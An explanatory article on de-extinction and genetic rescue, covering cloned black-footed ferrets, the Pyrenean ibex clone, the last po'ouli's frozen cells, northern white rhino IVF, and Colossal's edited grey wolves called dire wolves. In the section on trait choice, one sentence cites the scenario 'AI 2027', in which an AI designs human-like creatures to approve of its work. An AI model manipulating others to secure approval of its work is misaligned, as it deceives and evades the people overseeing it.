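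Only seven of the captured animals count as founders of today's population. Their descendants have produced more than 11,000 kits since 1987, and about 650 ferrets are alive now, according to *Evolving conservation* (vonHoldt, James and colleagues, 2026). Breeding cannot bring back gene variants that none of the seven carried. Managers have used frozen sperm to bring back genes from earlier generations, and about 140 ferrets have been born by artificial insemination with fresh or frozen sperm. Frozen sperm increased genetic diversity by only 0.2%, and freezing sperm cannot preserve anything from a female.

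Willa was a wild-caught female who died in 1988 and has no living descendants except through her clones. The Frozen Zoo kept her cells. In 2013 an official at the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which runs the ferret's recovery, watched an online event about de-extinction and invited its organiser, the nonprofit Revive & Restore, to see whether genetic technology could help the ferret. According to Revive & Restore's *Black-Footed Ferret Genetic Rescue*, the partners sequenced Willa's genome in 2014, got a federal permit in 2018 and began laboratory work on cloning in 2019. Most of the first seven years therefore went into planning, fundraising and getting permission. ViaGen again did the cloning, this time with eggs from domestic ferrets.

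The first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born on 10 December 2020 but never bred. In 2022, during an attempt at artificial insemination, vets found that her uterus had filled with fluid, and they removed it and her ovaries. Two more clones of Willa, Noreen and Antonia, were born in May 2023. Antonia mated with a three-year-old male, Urchin, and in June 2024 had three kits, one of which soon died. The survivors were a female, Sibert, and a male, Red Cloud. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Advancements for Black-footed Ferret Conservation Continue with New Offspring from Cloned Ferret* (2024) announced them as the first young of any cloned endangered species in the United States.

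In the summer of 2025, Antonia, Noreen and Antonia's offspring produced four more litters, with a total of six females and six males. Elizabeth Ann and Noreen had died by the time the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins* reported the births. Late that year, Revive & Restore's *Five Years Later* counted 15 ferrets with Willa's genes in the breeding population, which matches the total of Antonia, her first two surviving kits and the twelve born in 2025.

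### What an eighth founder adds

Revive & Restore says Willa has nearly three times the genetic diversity of the living population. The comparison is presumably with a typical living ferret's genome, because one animal has at most two versions of any gene and a population of hundreds can carry many more.

The benefit to the population depends on which kind of genetic variety is measured. A group of N unrelated founders who contribute equally carries on average 1 − 1/(2N) of the gene diversity of the population they came from. Seven founders carry 92.9% and eight carry 93.8%, a gain of less than one percentage point. The ferrets have less gene diversity than this formula gives, because the Meeteetse animals were probably related and the captive population has lost variants in every generation since.

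The gain is easier to see in rare variants. If Willa alone carried a certain version of a gene, the living ferrets, all descended from seven founders, lacked it and could not have regained it through breeding. Such a version might help ferrets survive a new disease or a warmer climate. Nobody knows yet which of her variants are useful, and some may be harmful.

Getting those variants into the population takes several kits, because each kit inherits a random half of its mother's genes. Two kits together carry about 75% of her genes on average, four carry 94% and five carry 97%. All three clones have Willa's nuclear genome, so for this purpose Antonia's and Noreen's kits count as the young of a single mother. Sibert and Red Cloud should together carry three-quarters of Willa's genes, and with at least one more kit from each clone in 2025, the share should be 94% or higher. More clones of Willa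 would add breeding females but no new genetic variants. Her genes could disappear again if only a few of the 15 carriers breed.

The domestic ferret eggs also left a small genetic trace, their mitochondrial DNA. Mothers pass this DNA to all their young, so Sibert should carry it and pass it to any young she has, while Red Cloud, as a male, will not pass his on. The cloned horses will not pass on domestic mitochondrial DNA either, because both are stallions. Sequencing confirmed that Kurt's came from a domestic mare, but his foals will get theirs from their mothers.

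### Still in captivity

In 2021 a Revive & Restore scientist told National Geographic that Elizabeth Ann's grandchildren or great-grandchildren might be released in 2024 or 2025. She had none, and the Fish and Wildlife Service had no plans to release Antonia or her first kits. At the end of 2025 Revive & Restore still said that Willa's genes would eventually spread to wild populations.

Wild ferrets have more urgent problems than a shortage of gene variants. About 300 remain in the wild, at sites where people have released captive-bred animals. In October, Koshmrl (2026) reported in *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse* that none could be found at Meeteetse, Wyoming, where the species had been rediscovered and where conservationists had reintroduced it in 2016. Plague was partly to blame, as was a drought that had reduced the prairie dog population. That same month, Koshmrl (2026)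 described another Wyoming site, Shirley Basin, as a rare relative success in *Black-footed ferrets aren't thriving anywhere*.

Willa's genes will not give ferrets more food, and they are not known to protect against plague. Revive & Restore and its partners are exploring whether gene editing could give ferrets heritable resistance to plague, so that they would no longer need vaccines. The Fish and Wildlife Service says that cloning cannot replace its work on habitat, disease and releases.

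### How many threatened species are banked

The ferret programme was possible because somebody saved Willa's cells in time. In a 2023 article in the journal *Zoo Biology*, Andrew Mooney and colleagues examined how often that has happened by comparing the Frozen Zoo's living cells with the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) inventory of extinction risk. They found 965 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians in the collection. According to The Wildlife Society's *Seeking a cool way to curb extinctions*, these included half of the species classed as extinct in the wild, which survive only in captivity or far outside their native range.

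Coverage of threatened species was much lower. IUCN's *Biobanks safeguarding biodiversity and preserving hope* reports that the collection had cells from 5% of the threatened species in those four groups. Mooney and colleagues calculated that sampling animals already in zoos and aquariums could add some 700 species and raise this to about 17%. Zoo animals are by far the easiest to sample, because a vet can take a little skin during a routine check. For nearly all the remaining species, somebody would have to find an animal in the wild, get permission to sample it, and bring the tissue to a laboratory while the cells were still alive.

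It is too late for some species because no living cells from them exist. *Cryo conservation* (2023), a press release on the study from Trinity College Dublin, cites the Yangtze river dolphin and a bat called the Christmas Island pipistrelle.

San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance wants to lead an effort to bank every endangered species by 2075. Its own laboratory could not do this alone. At 40 new species a year, the laboratory would need almost 18 years to bank just the 700 or so threatened species already in zoos, even if it accepted nothing else. The Alliance is helping partners in Kenya, Vietnam, Peru and Hawaii set up their own biobanks.

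A species can also count as banked when the freezer holds cells from only one animal. The Frozen Zoo averages fewer than nine animals per species, and a few well-sampled species, such as Przewalski's horse, raise that average. One cell line can add a founder to an existing population, as Willa's did, but it cannot start a new population.

### What the clones depended on

Kurt and Antonia were born into species with hundreds of living members. Breeders could compare the frozen cells with the living animals and choose a donor whose genes were rare. Antonia had Urchin to mate with, and zoos already knew how to house ferrets, feed them and raise their kits.

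Each species also has a common domestic relative that could supply eggs and surrogate mothers. Laboratories had cloned domestic horses by 2003 and domestic ferrets by 2006 for reasons unrelated to conservation, and ViaGen had built its business on cloning pets and livestock. Among mammals, cloning with another species' eggs has produced live young only where the two lineages split less than about 6.5 million years ago. The Frozen Zoo's 11,000th cell line, added in 2023, came from a blue-eyed black lemur, and lemurs have no domestic relatives.

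The gaur and the banteng also had living populations, and domestic cattle to carry the embryos, but neither project continued long enough to contribute to a breeding herd. The banteng team stopped after one infertile bull, partly because other reproductive methods looked more useful. The ferret programme was in a similar position in 2022, when Elizabeth Ann, its one healthy clone, lost her uterus and could not breed. But the Fish and Wildlife Service still wanted Willa's genes in its breeding population, so the partners made two more clones from her cells.

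## The Pyrenean ibex, the po'ouli and the northern white rhino

The cloned horses and ferrets joined species that were already breeding. But the Pyrenean ibex and the po'ouli, a Hawaiian bird, are extinct, and only two northern white rhinos remain, both females that cannot carry a calf. Scientists froze living cells from all three. They have used the cells to clone one ibex, which lived for a few minutes after birth, but no po'ouli. For the rhino, they have made 39 embryos from frozen sperm and fresh eggs, but no calf has been born. The ibex and the rhino are subspecies with close living relatives, whereas the po'ouli was the only species in its genus.

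### Celia's cells

The Pyrenean ibex, or bucardo, was one of four subspecies of the Spanish ibex, a wild mountain goat. Hunters prized its curved horns, and its numbers fell for two centuries. Attempts to breed the survivors in the 1980s failed. By 1997 only one was left, a 13-year-old female called Celia (Hale, 2026, *In 2000, Celia Was The Last Animal Of Her Kind*). In April 1999 a wildlife vet, Alberto Fernández-Arias, captured her with a blowpipe and took cell samples from her ear and flank. A laboratory grew the cells and froze them in liquid nitrogen. Celia died in January 2000, when a tree fell on her.

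José Folch, of an agricultural research centre in Aragon, led a Spanish and French team that tried to clone her by nuclear transfer. The eggs came from domestic goats. The surrogates were Spanish ibex of another subspecies, or hybrids between ibex and domestic goats. Folch and colleagues (2009), in *First birth of an animal from an extinct subspecies*, describe two experiments, which together give these counts:

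| Step | Number | Success at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Embryos made from Celia's cells and goat eggs | 439 | |
| Embryos transferred | 208 | 47% of embryos |
| Surrogates that received them | 57 | |
| Pregnancies | 7 | 12% of surrogates |
| Live births | 1 | 14% of pregnancies |
| Clones that survived the first day | 0 | |

The team also tested when to transfer the embryos. In the first experiment, they put 30 embryos of three to six cells into the oviducts of five surrogates and kept the other 255 in culture for a week. They then placed 24 of these older embryos in the wombs of eight surrogates, none of which became pregnant. In the second experiment, they transferred all 154 embryos early, into oviducts. Early transfer to 49 surrogates produced all seven pregnancies, but the difference may be due to chance. At a rate of one pregnancy per seven surrogates, all eight surrogates given older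 embryos would fail to become pregnant about 29% of the time.

Fernández-Arias delivered the clone by caesarean section on 30 July 2003. She weighed 2.6 kg, looked normal and had a normal heartbeat, but she could not breathe properly. The team had oxygen and drugs ready, but she died within about ten minutes because her lungs were malformed. DNA tests confirmed that she was Celia's clone. Folch told Marcos (2009), in the interview *La clonación para multiplicar animales desaparecidos es el último recurso*, that only 1 to 4% of cloning attempts produced an animal that reached adulthood.

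Those odds have since improved for cattle and mice, and a team with enough money and goats could probably have produced a healthy copy of Celia. That would have revived only one individual. Restoring the population was already impossible when Fernández-Arias took the samples, because Celia was the only animal left.

### Why one goat was not enough

All clones of Celia would be female. Nobody had stored cells or sperm from a male, so the bucardo's Y chromosome is gone. The clones would also lack most or all of the bucardo's mitochondrial DNA, since their mitochondria would come from domestic goats.

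Her cells also had little genetic variety. A single founder carries on average half of the gene diversity of the population it came from, by the formula used for the ferrets, 1 − 1/(2N). Celia carried less because she was highly homozygous, meaning that for many genes her two copies were the same. García-González and Margalida (2014), in *The Arguments against Cloning the Pyrenean Wild Goat*, add that she was old and infertile and may have had a heart disease that her clones could have inherited.

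Breeders could have mated the clones with males of another subspecies to produce kids that were half bucardo. Mating the male kids with more clones of Celia would have produced a generation that was three-quarters bucardo, and repeating the process would have produced one that was seven-eighths. But every bucardo gene in the herd would have come from Celia. The three-quarter animals would already have been as inbred as the offspring of a brother and sister, and each further round would have made the herd more like Celia without recovering any genetic variation from the rest of her population.

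Unusually, habitat was not much of a problem. García-González and Margalida accept that the mountains had hardly changed since the bucardo disappeared. More than 100 Spanish ibex of another subspecies were breeding and spreading just 20 km from where Celia had lived. One of their main arguments against cloning was that helping those goats into the Pyrenees would cost less and be more likely to work.

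In February 2009 Folch told Choi (2009), in *First Extinct-Animal Clone Created*, that he planned to try again that year or the next. By then, according to Hale, the money had run out and many of the researchers were no longer working together. Around 2013 the Aragon centre began a new project, which García-González and Margalida describe as renewed cloning trials. But in remarks reported by The Scientist, Fernández-Arias said the team only wanted to know whether Celia's cells were still alive after 14 years, and was not starting a recovery plan. No one has announced a second clone since.

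In 2026 another Spanish team produced Spanish ibex by in vitro fertilisation. They took eggs and sperm from dead animals on two hunting reserves, froze the resulting embryos and transferred them to five surrogates. Club de Caza's *Spain Records the World’s First In Vitro Births of Spanish Ibex* reports that three kids were born, two of them healthy. The third died because its surrogate mother produced no colostrum, the first milk. The five surrogates therefore produced more living young than the 57 that Folch's team used. The method could protect the surviving ibex against a future epidemic, but it needs eggs and sperm, so it cannot work with skin cells from one female. The sperm also has to be collected within about eight hours of death.

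### Three po'ouli in three valleys

University of Hawaii students discovered the po'ouli in 1973, in wet forest on the slopes of Haleakalā on the island of Maui. It was a stocky brown bird with a black mask, from the honeycreeper family found only in Hawaii, and ate mainly native snails. A 1980 survey estimated the population at 140 from only a few sightings. Feral pigs were damaging the forest, and managers fenced them out of the upper part of the reserve in 1991. But Maui Forest Bird Recovery Project's *Po’ouli* says that there was little research there until the mid-1990s because of a lack of funds. A search that began in 1994 found fewer than ten birds, and by 1997 there were three.

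The three po'ouli lived in separate home ranges and apparently never met. Researchers caught each bird and put on leg bands. They also took feathers for DNA tests, because nobody could tell the sexes apart by eye. Laboratories disagreed, and the only one that was confident reported two females and a male.

In April 2002, after practising on a more common honeycreeper, a team caught one of the po'ouli thought to be female and carried her for an hour and a quarter across the mountain. They fitted a radio transmitter and released her near dusk, close to where the male had been seen. They hoped the two would meet in the morning, but by the next day she was heading home.

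Two months later the agencies decided to bring all three birds into captivity. It took until September 2004 to catch one, an old one-eyed male, and he died on 26 November. The other two had probably died by then as well. Observers last saw one in December 2003 and the other in February 2004, according to Environment Hawai‘i's *As Aged Po`ouli Dies, Authorities Rethink Plans to Save Birds in Captivity*.

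The Maui project says the captive bird was the one that the laboratories had identified as male, but Environment Hawai‘i's *Though Time in Captivity was Short, HR-2 Gave Researchers Much to Ponder* (2005) says he was one of the two they had identified as female. If the article is right, the feather tests were wrong about at least one bird, and the pair in the 2002 experiment may not have been a female and a male.

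### A cell line that nobody can turn into a bird

Zoo staff pulled out some of the bird's tail feathers, hoping that the new ones would supply living cells, but he died before they could. Within hours of his death, staff from San Diego had taken tissue from the body, minced it and put it in a nutrient solution. Freezing bird cells was still new in 2004, and cells from an old animal are hard to grow, but the researcher Marlys Houck succeeded, and the cells went into the Frozen Zoo.

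They stayed there for about two decades, until researchers thawed one vial to sequence the genome. San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance's *New Study Finds Recovery Is Still Possible for Critically Endangered Hawaiian Honeycreeper* (2025) reports that even this last bird had high genetic diversity. That makes its cells a better starting point than Celia's, but the diversity is also a risk. A population with many gene variants usually carries some harmful ones whose effects stay hidden until relatives breed with each other, and all the descendants of a single bird would be related.

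Getting a po'ouli from these cells would take several steps that nobody has managed. Nuclear transfer does not work in birds, so researchers would have to turn the body cells into germ cells and get a host bird of another species to produce po'ouli sperm or eggs from them. Researchers have grown even natural germ cells long term for only a few kinds of bird, such as chickens and geese. The po'ouli was also a songbird, and every songbird examined so far has an extra chromosome in its germ cells that body cells like these lack.

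The bird was also male, which creates the reverse of the problem with Celia. Only female birds have a W chromosome, so his cells do not contain one. Even if the method worked and a host bird produced po'ouli sperm, there would be no female po'ouli whose eggs it could fertilise.

In May 2026 Colossal announced an artificial egg in which a chicken embryo had developed until it hatched, according to Ara's *The company Colossal creates an artificial egg to incubate extinct birds* (2026). Such an egg could one day help with birds whose eggs no living species can lay, but it cannot yet be used for the po'ouli because there is no po'ouli embryo to put in it.

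The forest would not be safe for the birds either. Mosquitoes, which people brought to Hawaii, spread avian malaria, and rising temperatures let them live higher up the mountains. Only 17 of about 60 honeycreeper species survive. One of them, the ʻakikiki of Kauaʻi, is extinct in the wild, with around 40 birds in captivity. Conservationists are releasing male mosquitoes that cannot produce young with wild females, and if this works, it will help the living species first. However, the last po'ouli had a mild malaria infection that he had probably carried for years, so his species may have had some resistance.

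### The last two northern white rhinos

Northern white rhinos once lived from southern Chad to Uganda. Poachers killed them for their horns, and wars in the region made it hard to protect them. In the 1990s the last wild population, in Garamba National Park in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, still had 20 to 30 animals.

Two plans to start a second breeding group failed for reasons unrelated to biology. In 1995 conservationists proposed moving some of the Garamba rhinos to another African country if the zoos in San Diego and Dvůr Králové, in the Czech Republic, sent their rhinos too, but the zoos declined. In 2005 the Congolese government agreed to send four or five animals to Kenya, then changed its mind after a former park employee stirred up opposition. Save the Rhino's *Can we save the Northern white rhino?* describes the 2005 plan as the last realistic chance of creating a breeding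 population. The last confirmed sighting in the wild was in August 2005.

The Czech zoo sent two males and two females to the Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Kenya in 2009, hoping that a more natural setting would encourage them to breed. They mated but produced no calves. In 2014 vets found that both females had serious disease of the reproductive tract, which is common in female rhinos that have gone a long time without breeding. The males died in 2014 and 2018, leaving Najin, born in 1989, and her daughter Fatu, born in 2000, who live under armed guard.

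BioRescue, a consortium led by the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research in Berlin, has been trying since 2019 to produce calves from them by IVF. The procedure combines work in Kenya, Italy and Germany:

1. Vets collect eggs from Fatu's ovaries. The operation carries some risk, and they do it at most three times a year.
2. The Avantea laboratory in Cremona, Italy, matures the eggs and fertilises them with thawed sperm from northern white bulls that have died.
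3. The embryos go into liquid nitrogen in Cremona and Berlin.
4. In Kenya, a female southern white rhino who will serve as surrogate usually mates with a sterile bull shortly before the transfer.
5. Vets put the surrogate under full anaesthesia and place a thawed embryo in her womb. A pregnancy lasts about 16 months.

Southern white rhinos are the obvious surrogates because they belong to the same species and numbered about 20,000 when BioRescue compiled its *Northern White Rhino* page. But they are wild animals weighing around two tonnes, and only a few are in the programme.

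### Thirty-nine embryos and no calf

BioRescue first tested the transfer with southern white embryos, which are easier to replace. Seven early attempts in European zoos failed. On 24 September 2023 the team placed a southern white embryo in a surrogate called Curra at Ol Pejeta, and it implanted. Leibniz-IZW's *World’s first successful embryo transfer in rhinos* describes a 70-day pregnancy, the first from an embryo transfer in any rhino, with a well-developed male embryo 6.4 cm long.

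Curra died during that pregnancy from a Clostridia infection unrelated to the transfer. She died within an hour of falling ill, according to IFLScience. The team vaccinated the other rhinos and had to set up a new group of surrogates before it could continue.

It transferred the first northern white embryo in July 2024, one each in December 2024 and May 2025, and three more in the second half of 2025. None of the six led to a lasting pregnancy. In April, Ol Pejeta Conservancy's *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026) reported that 39 embryos had been produced and that two new surrogates, both of which had already had calves, had joined the programme. Space Daily's *Only two northern white rhinos are left* (2026) gave the same figures in September. With six embryos used, about 33 should be left.

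Six failures are too few to show that the method doesn't work. If each transfer had a one-in-three chance of success, six straight failures would happen about 9% of the time. At one in ten, they would happen 53% of the time. BioRescue says human IVF took more than 100 attempts to work. But doctors working on human IVF could find new patients, whereas BioRescue has one egg donor, now 26, from a subspecies that lives up to about 40 years. Her 22 egg collections have produced fewer than two embryos each. If the success rate is one in ten, the embryos in storage would produce about three calves.

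All of those calves would have the same mother. BioRescue collected eggs from Najin three times, got no embryos from them, and stopped, so all 39 embryos are Fatu's. The two males that moved to Kenya with her were her grandfather and her half-brother, so neither would have been a good mate for her even if he had lived.

### Stem cells and the missing founders

Frozen body cells could supply more parents. BioRescue counts 12 cell lines in the San Diego and Berlin collections, which trace back to eight presumably unrelated founders. It also has semen from four bulls. The oldest San Diego lines date from 1979, when northern white rhinos still lived in the wild in several countries.

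BioRescue's partners want to turn these skin cells into stem cells, and then into eggs and sperm. Fertilisation and transfer would follow as before. A laboratory could in principle make as many eggs as it wanted without operating on Fatu. So far, germ cells made this way have produced young only in rodents. The embryos would also need the same surrogates as those made by IVF, so this method will not help if the transfers keep failing.

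A rough calculation shows how much gene diversity the extra founders would add. The share of gene diversity that founders' descendants retain is 1 − ½Σp², where p is each founder's share of the descendants' genes. If Fatu had equal numbers of calves by four bulls, her share would be one half and each bull's would be one eighth. The calves would then retain 84%, on the generous assumption that none of the five founders are related. The descendants of eight unrelated founders with equal shares would retain 94%.

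Save the Rhino, a British charity, says a viable population needs at least 20 unrelated founders. Twenty would retain 97.5% of the gene diversity, only slightly more than eight would. The difference is larger for rare variants. A gene variant that makes up 5% of the copies in a wild population has a 44% chance of being absent from eight founders and a 13% chance of being absent from twenty. Cloning and stem-cell work cannot recover a variant if nobody sampled an animal that had it.

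Recovery from eight founders may still be possible. Southern white rhinos recovered from fewer than 50 animals to about 20,000, and Przewalski's horse recovered from 12. BioRescue has also considered crossing northern with southern white rhinos, which would solve the shortage of mates and preserve some northern genes in living animals. The calves would be hybrids, though, and a century of such crosses could leave a southern white population in which only a few animals have a northern grandparent.

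### Whether the money should go elsewhere

Some conservationists think the project is a poor use of money. An article in The Conversation argued that anyone who can raise millions of pounds to resurrect the northern white rhino should spend the money on protecting southern white rhinos from poachers, or on the rarer Asian rhinos. It also asked what useful genes the 13 sampled northern animals have that southern ones lack. Save the Rhino wants the effort, including IVF research, to go to species that still have a chance. It puts the Javan and Sumatran rhinos at fewer than 100 each.

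Popular Mechanics put the cost of the bioengineering effort at $20 million in a headline, a large sum for conservation. Money can also do a lot for living rhinos. The nonprofit African Parks bought a struggling herd of 2,000 southern white rhinos in 2023 and plans to move them to new homes across Africa, according to National Geographic's *What Does It Take to Move 2,000 Rhinos?* (2026).

BioRescue's answer is that northern white rhinos have genes suited to their region, perhaps including resistance to local diseases, and that they were important grazers there. It also presents the project as a blueprint for saving other species close to extinction. In a survey it published in February 2026, people in Germany, Italy and the Czech Republic broadly supported assisted reproduction for wildlife when combined with habitat protection.

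The argument about local genes is plausible but untested, and southern white rhinos could probably do much of the grazing. The case for helping other species is stronger, because Curra's was the first rhino pregnancy achieved by embryo transfer. Even Save the Rhino thinks the techniques could help the Sumatran and Javan rhinos, though they may not be ready in time.

The objection also assumes that the money would otherwise have gone to rhinos in the wild. Save the Rhino itself thinks this unlikely. Germany's research ministry helps fund BioRescue, and it would probably have given a grant for reproductive and stem-cell research to another laboratory, not to rangers. The assumption is more plausible for public donations, since a donor who wants to save rhinos could give to either BioRescue or conservation in the wild.

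### What blocked each revival

Five obstacles come up in these cases, and each animal faced a different combination of them.

| Obstacle | Pyrenean ibex | Po'ouli | Northern white rhino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Cloning worked once, but the newborn died | No method for making a bird from body cells | Embryos form, but no transfer has led to a lasting pregnancy |
| Surrogates | Available | No tested host species | Available, but few in the programme and hard to handle |
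| Money | Ran out after one birth | Too little for early fieldwork; more now would not produce a bird soon | Enough to keep going so far |
| Animals sampled | One female | One male | Twelve cell lines, and semen from four bulls |
| Safe habitat | Probably enough | Malaria in the remaining forest | Very little in the former range |

Money and technique often go together. More money would have bought Folch's team more attempts, and possibly a healthy clone. Money would have helped the po'ouli most in the 1980s, when there were still birds to study and sample. Today it could pay for research on bird stem cells, but it probably couldn't bring the po'ouli back.

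Habitat matters less in the early stages, because a first calf or chick can live in captivity. BioRescue plans to keep its calves in a guarded 700-acre enclosure at Ol Pejeta and says that a return to the former range may take 50 to 70 years. By then the countries in that range may be safer for rhinos or have even less room for them.

Sampling too few animals is the only one of the five that nobody can fix later. Techniques improve, donors can come forward, and governments can protect land, but there are no male bucardos left to sample, and the chance to freeze cells from a female po'ouli ended in 2004 at the latest. In both cases, people had handled other animals earlier. Breeders worked with bucardos in the 1980s, and researchers held all three of the last po'ouli in 1997 and 1998. The researchers took feathers for DNA tests, but nobody established a cell line.

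## Colossal's dire wolves and the planned mammoth

The dire wolf, a large North American predator that died out about 13,000 years ago, left only bones and teeth with broken DNA, whereas the last po'ouli left living cells. Colossal Biosciences read what it could of the dire wolf DNA, edited the DNA in cells from living grey wolves at a few chosen points, and cloned the edited cells. Five animals have been born so far. Colossal calls them dire wolves, but many outside scientists consider them genetically modified grey wolves.

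### A genome pieced together on a wolf template

The DNA came from a tooth found in Ohio, about 13,000 years old, and a skull found in Idaho, probably more than 72,000 years old. A team led by Colossal's scientists, Gedman, Pirovich and colleagues (2025), in *On the ancestry and evolution of the extinct dire wolf*, explain how they turned it into a sequence. The fragments were on average 69 DNA letters long, whereas a wolf chromosome has tens of millions. Pieces that short cannot be joined up without a template, so the team used the genome of a grey wolf from Greenland:

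1. They matched each fragment to the place in the grey wolf genome that it most resembled.
2. Where the dire wolf fragments differed from the grey wolf's letters, they corrected the template.
3. They matched all the fragments again. The corrected template now caught some that had been too different to fit before.
4. After six rounds, they blanked out every position that too few fragments covered.

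The reconstructed genome differs from the grey wolf genome in 14,569,091 places, and 16.84% of it is blank. Some of the missing DNA cannot be recovered this way, because fragments that resemble nothing in the grey wolf template drop out. The record is therefore probably weakest where dire wolves were least like grey wolves. Gedman and colleagues also say that pieces this short cannot reveal large rearrangements, in which long stretches of DNA have moved, multiplied or disappeared.

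Even so, the sequence is good enough to trace the ancestry of dire wolves. Their lineage split from those of living members of the dog family about 4.5 million years ago. About two-thirds of their ancestry came from a sister lineage to grey wolves, coyotes and dholes (Asian wild dogs), and the rest from a more distant branch near the South American members of the family. The team also found 80 genes that seem to have changed under natural selection in the dire wolf's lineage.

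### From edited cells to five pups

To make an animal, Colossal started with living cells from a grey wolf's blood. Its scientists made 20 edits in 14 genes using CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point so that the sequence there can be changed. None of the ancient DNA went into the cells. The scientists then cloned the edited cells by nuclear transfer, using dogs to supply the eggs and carry the embryos for nine weeks (Kluger, 2026, *The Woolly Mammoth’s Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected*).

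This route avoids most of the problems that stopped the ibex and the rhino. Dogs are plentiful, and other laboratories had already used them to clone grey wolves. The method used no dire wolf nucleus, so none had to work inside a foreign egg. The animals' mitochondrial DNA should come mostly or entirely from the dogs that supplied the eggs. The animals have none of the dire wolf's own mitochondrial genome, although Gedman and colleagues had reconstructed it far more thoroughly than the rest, with an average of 158 fragments covering each position.

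The table gives the births to date, with weights from The Straits Times' *US biotech firm announces birth of two more dire wolves* (2026).

| Animal | Born | Grey wolf donor | Latest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romulus | 1 October 2024 | First | 60.8 kg |
| Remus | 1 October 2024 | First | 59.9 kg |
| Khaleesi | January 2025 | First | 46.3 kg, still growing |
| Baer | 18 September 2026 | Second | 9.1 kg at ten weeks |
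| Ghost | 30 October 2026 | Second | 2.5 kg at four weeks |

Colossal announced the first three wolves in April 2025 and the last two on 1 December 2026. They live on a guarded preserve that the company says covers 2,000 acres, at a location it keeps secret. Ben Lamm, its chief executive, wants a pack of six to eight and, later, natural breeding. Matt James, its chief animal officer, told National Geographic that the aim is a self-sustaining population in captivity (*What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals*, 2026). The company might add more reserves, but it does not plan to release the animals into the wild.

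The five animals cannot breed with one another because both donors were male, so all five have male chromosomes. Khaleesi unexpectedly developed a female body, but has no working ovaries. Colossal plans to make females next, from the cells of female grey wolves, but it is still some way from a living population.

Two donors are also very few founders. By the formula used earlier for the ferrets, two unrelated animals carry on average 75% of the gene diversity of the population they came from. Twelve carry about 96%, and some captive breeding programmes have used only that many. The 50 that James calls the gold standard carry 99%. Colossal can probably find 50 grey wolves, but they would add only grey wolf diversity. A pack founded from them could be healthy and still have no more dire wolf DNA than Romulus has. In a statement carried by Lapointe (2026), in *Colossal Biosciences Unveils 2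 New Dire Wolf Pups*, the company accepts that the genetic variety of such populations comes from their donors' genomes and not from the edits.

### Twenty edits and 14.6 million differences

If each edit counts as one difference removed, the share of the gap between the two genomes that Colossal closed is:

20 ÷ 14,569,091 ≈ 0.0000014, or about one in 728,000.

According to Scientific American, only 15 of the 20 edits copy a variant found in dire wolves, which lowers the share to about one in 971,000.

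The raw proportion can mislead, though, because most differences between two related genomes have little or no effect on the animal. Some of the 14.6 million would also turn up between one grey wolf and another. If only 1% of these differences matter, that leaves about 146,000, and 20 edits would cover one in 7,300. But the total omits the large rearrangements and any differences in the unreadable stretches. Nobody knows how many changes it would take to make an animal that a dire wolf would have accepted as a mate, but 20 is very unlikely to be enough.

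Colossal prefers to stress how similar dire wolves and grey wolves are. In *How Did Dire Wolves Go Extinct?*, it puts the similarity at 99.5% and says that this made the dire wolf a workable candidate. The preprint's numbers roughly agree, since 14.6 million differences in about 2.3 billion readable letters come to 0.6%. But unedited grey wolves are just as similar, so the figure shows that the grey wolf is a good starting point and doesn't measure how much of the dire wolf has come back.

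### How Colossal chose the traits

With only 20 edits to make, Colossal had to choose which traits to change. It chose ones that people can see: a bigger body, a broader head, heavier muscles, and a thick white coat.

For some of these features, Colossal did not use the dire wolf's own genes. Lab Online's *Colossal announces 'de-extinction' of the dire wolf* gives the example of *LCORL*, a gene that affects body size. Colossal's scientists predicted that the dire wolf's version would act much like one found in large dog breeds, but they worried about how it might interact with the thousands of grey wolf genes they were leaving unchanged, so they used the version found in the largest grey wolves. Colossal also inferred from the genome that dire wolves were pale because of changes in three pigment genes. Changes in those genes can leave a grey wolf deaf or blind, so the scientists produced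 a white coat by disabling two other genes.

These decisions were sensible if the aim was healthy pups, and insisting on accuracy would have been cruel. But as a result, two of the animals' most striking features, their size and colour, come partly from genetic changes that dire wolves may never have had.

Dire wolves may not have been white, either. An artist's reconstruction published with an earlier genetic study, and reproduced in Scientific American's *Dire Wolves Were Not Really Wolves, New Genetic Clues Reveal*, gave them reddish-brown coats. That was also informed guesswork, since there was no dire wolf skin to copy. The best-known dire wolf in *Game of Thrones*, after which Colossal named Ghost, is white. George R. R. Martin, who wrote the books the series is based on, is an investor in the company and a co-author of the preprint. When the first pups appeared in 2025, National Geographic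 said they looked more like the television animals than the fossil ones.

Behaviour is harder still to copy. Kluger includes howling and whining among the features Colossal reproduced, but nobody has ever heard a dire wolf. Staff bottle-fed the pups around the clock and later stepped back so that they could live as a pack. Lamm says the older three now hunt together. They had no adult dire wolf to teach them, so they will have worked out their behaviour for themselves or inherited it from grey wolves. There are also no observations of living dire wolves to compare them with.

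Gaps in the record only partly explain this, since Colossal knew of more than 14 million differences and copied 15. Editing takes effort, every extra change adds risk to the pups, and a company that needs to show investors a result has good reason to start with visible changes. Colossal made a new kind of animal that suits its purposes, which were fairly benign. A maker with other purposes would choose other traits. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, an AI designs human-like creatures to approve of its work.

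### Whether they are dire wolves

Colossal's case for calling its animals dire wolves depends on defining species by their traits. Beth Shapiro, its chief scientist, has appealed to the morphological species concept, which groups organisms by their form. Palaeontologists have to classify animals this way because they usually have only bones. On this view, an animal with the dire wolf's distinctive features is a dire wolf, whatever its ancestry.

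The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne replied in *Colossal Biosciences responds to criticism of the dire wolf de-extinction* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025) with the biological species concept, which defines a species as a group whose members interbreed in nature. Fertile animals with 20 edits could presumably breed with grey wolves, which would make them grey wolves. This test is hard to apply to the dog family, because wolves, coyotes and dogs often interbreed and the dire wolf itself arose from a cross between two lineages. That difficulty doesn't help Colossal much, because an edited grey wolf still doesn't belong to a lineage that separated 4.5 million years ago.

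The company has not been consistent either. On its website, it says it has restored a species and returned it "to its rightful place in the ecosystem", but also that it has no plans to release any of the animals. Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* reports that Shapiro told New Scientist in May 2025, "Our animals are grey wolves with 20 edits that are cloned." She added that the company had said so from the start and that "dire wolves" was a colloquial name. This month Lamm again said "They are dire wolves", and called the objection a matter of words and taxonomy, not biology.

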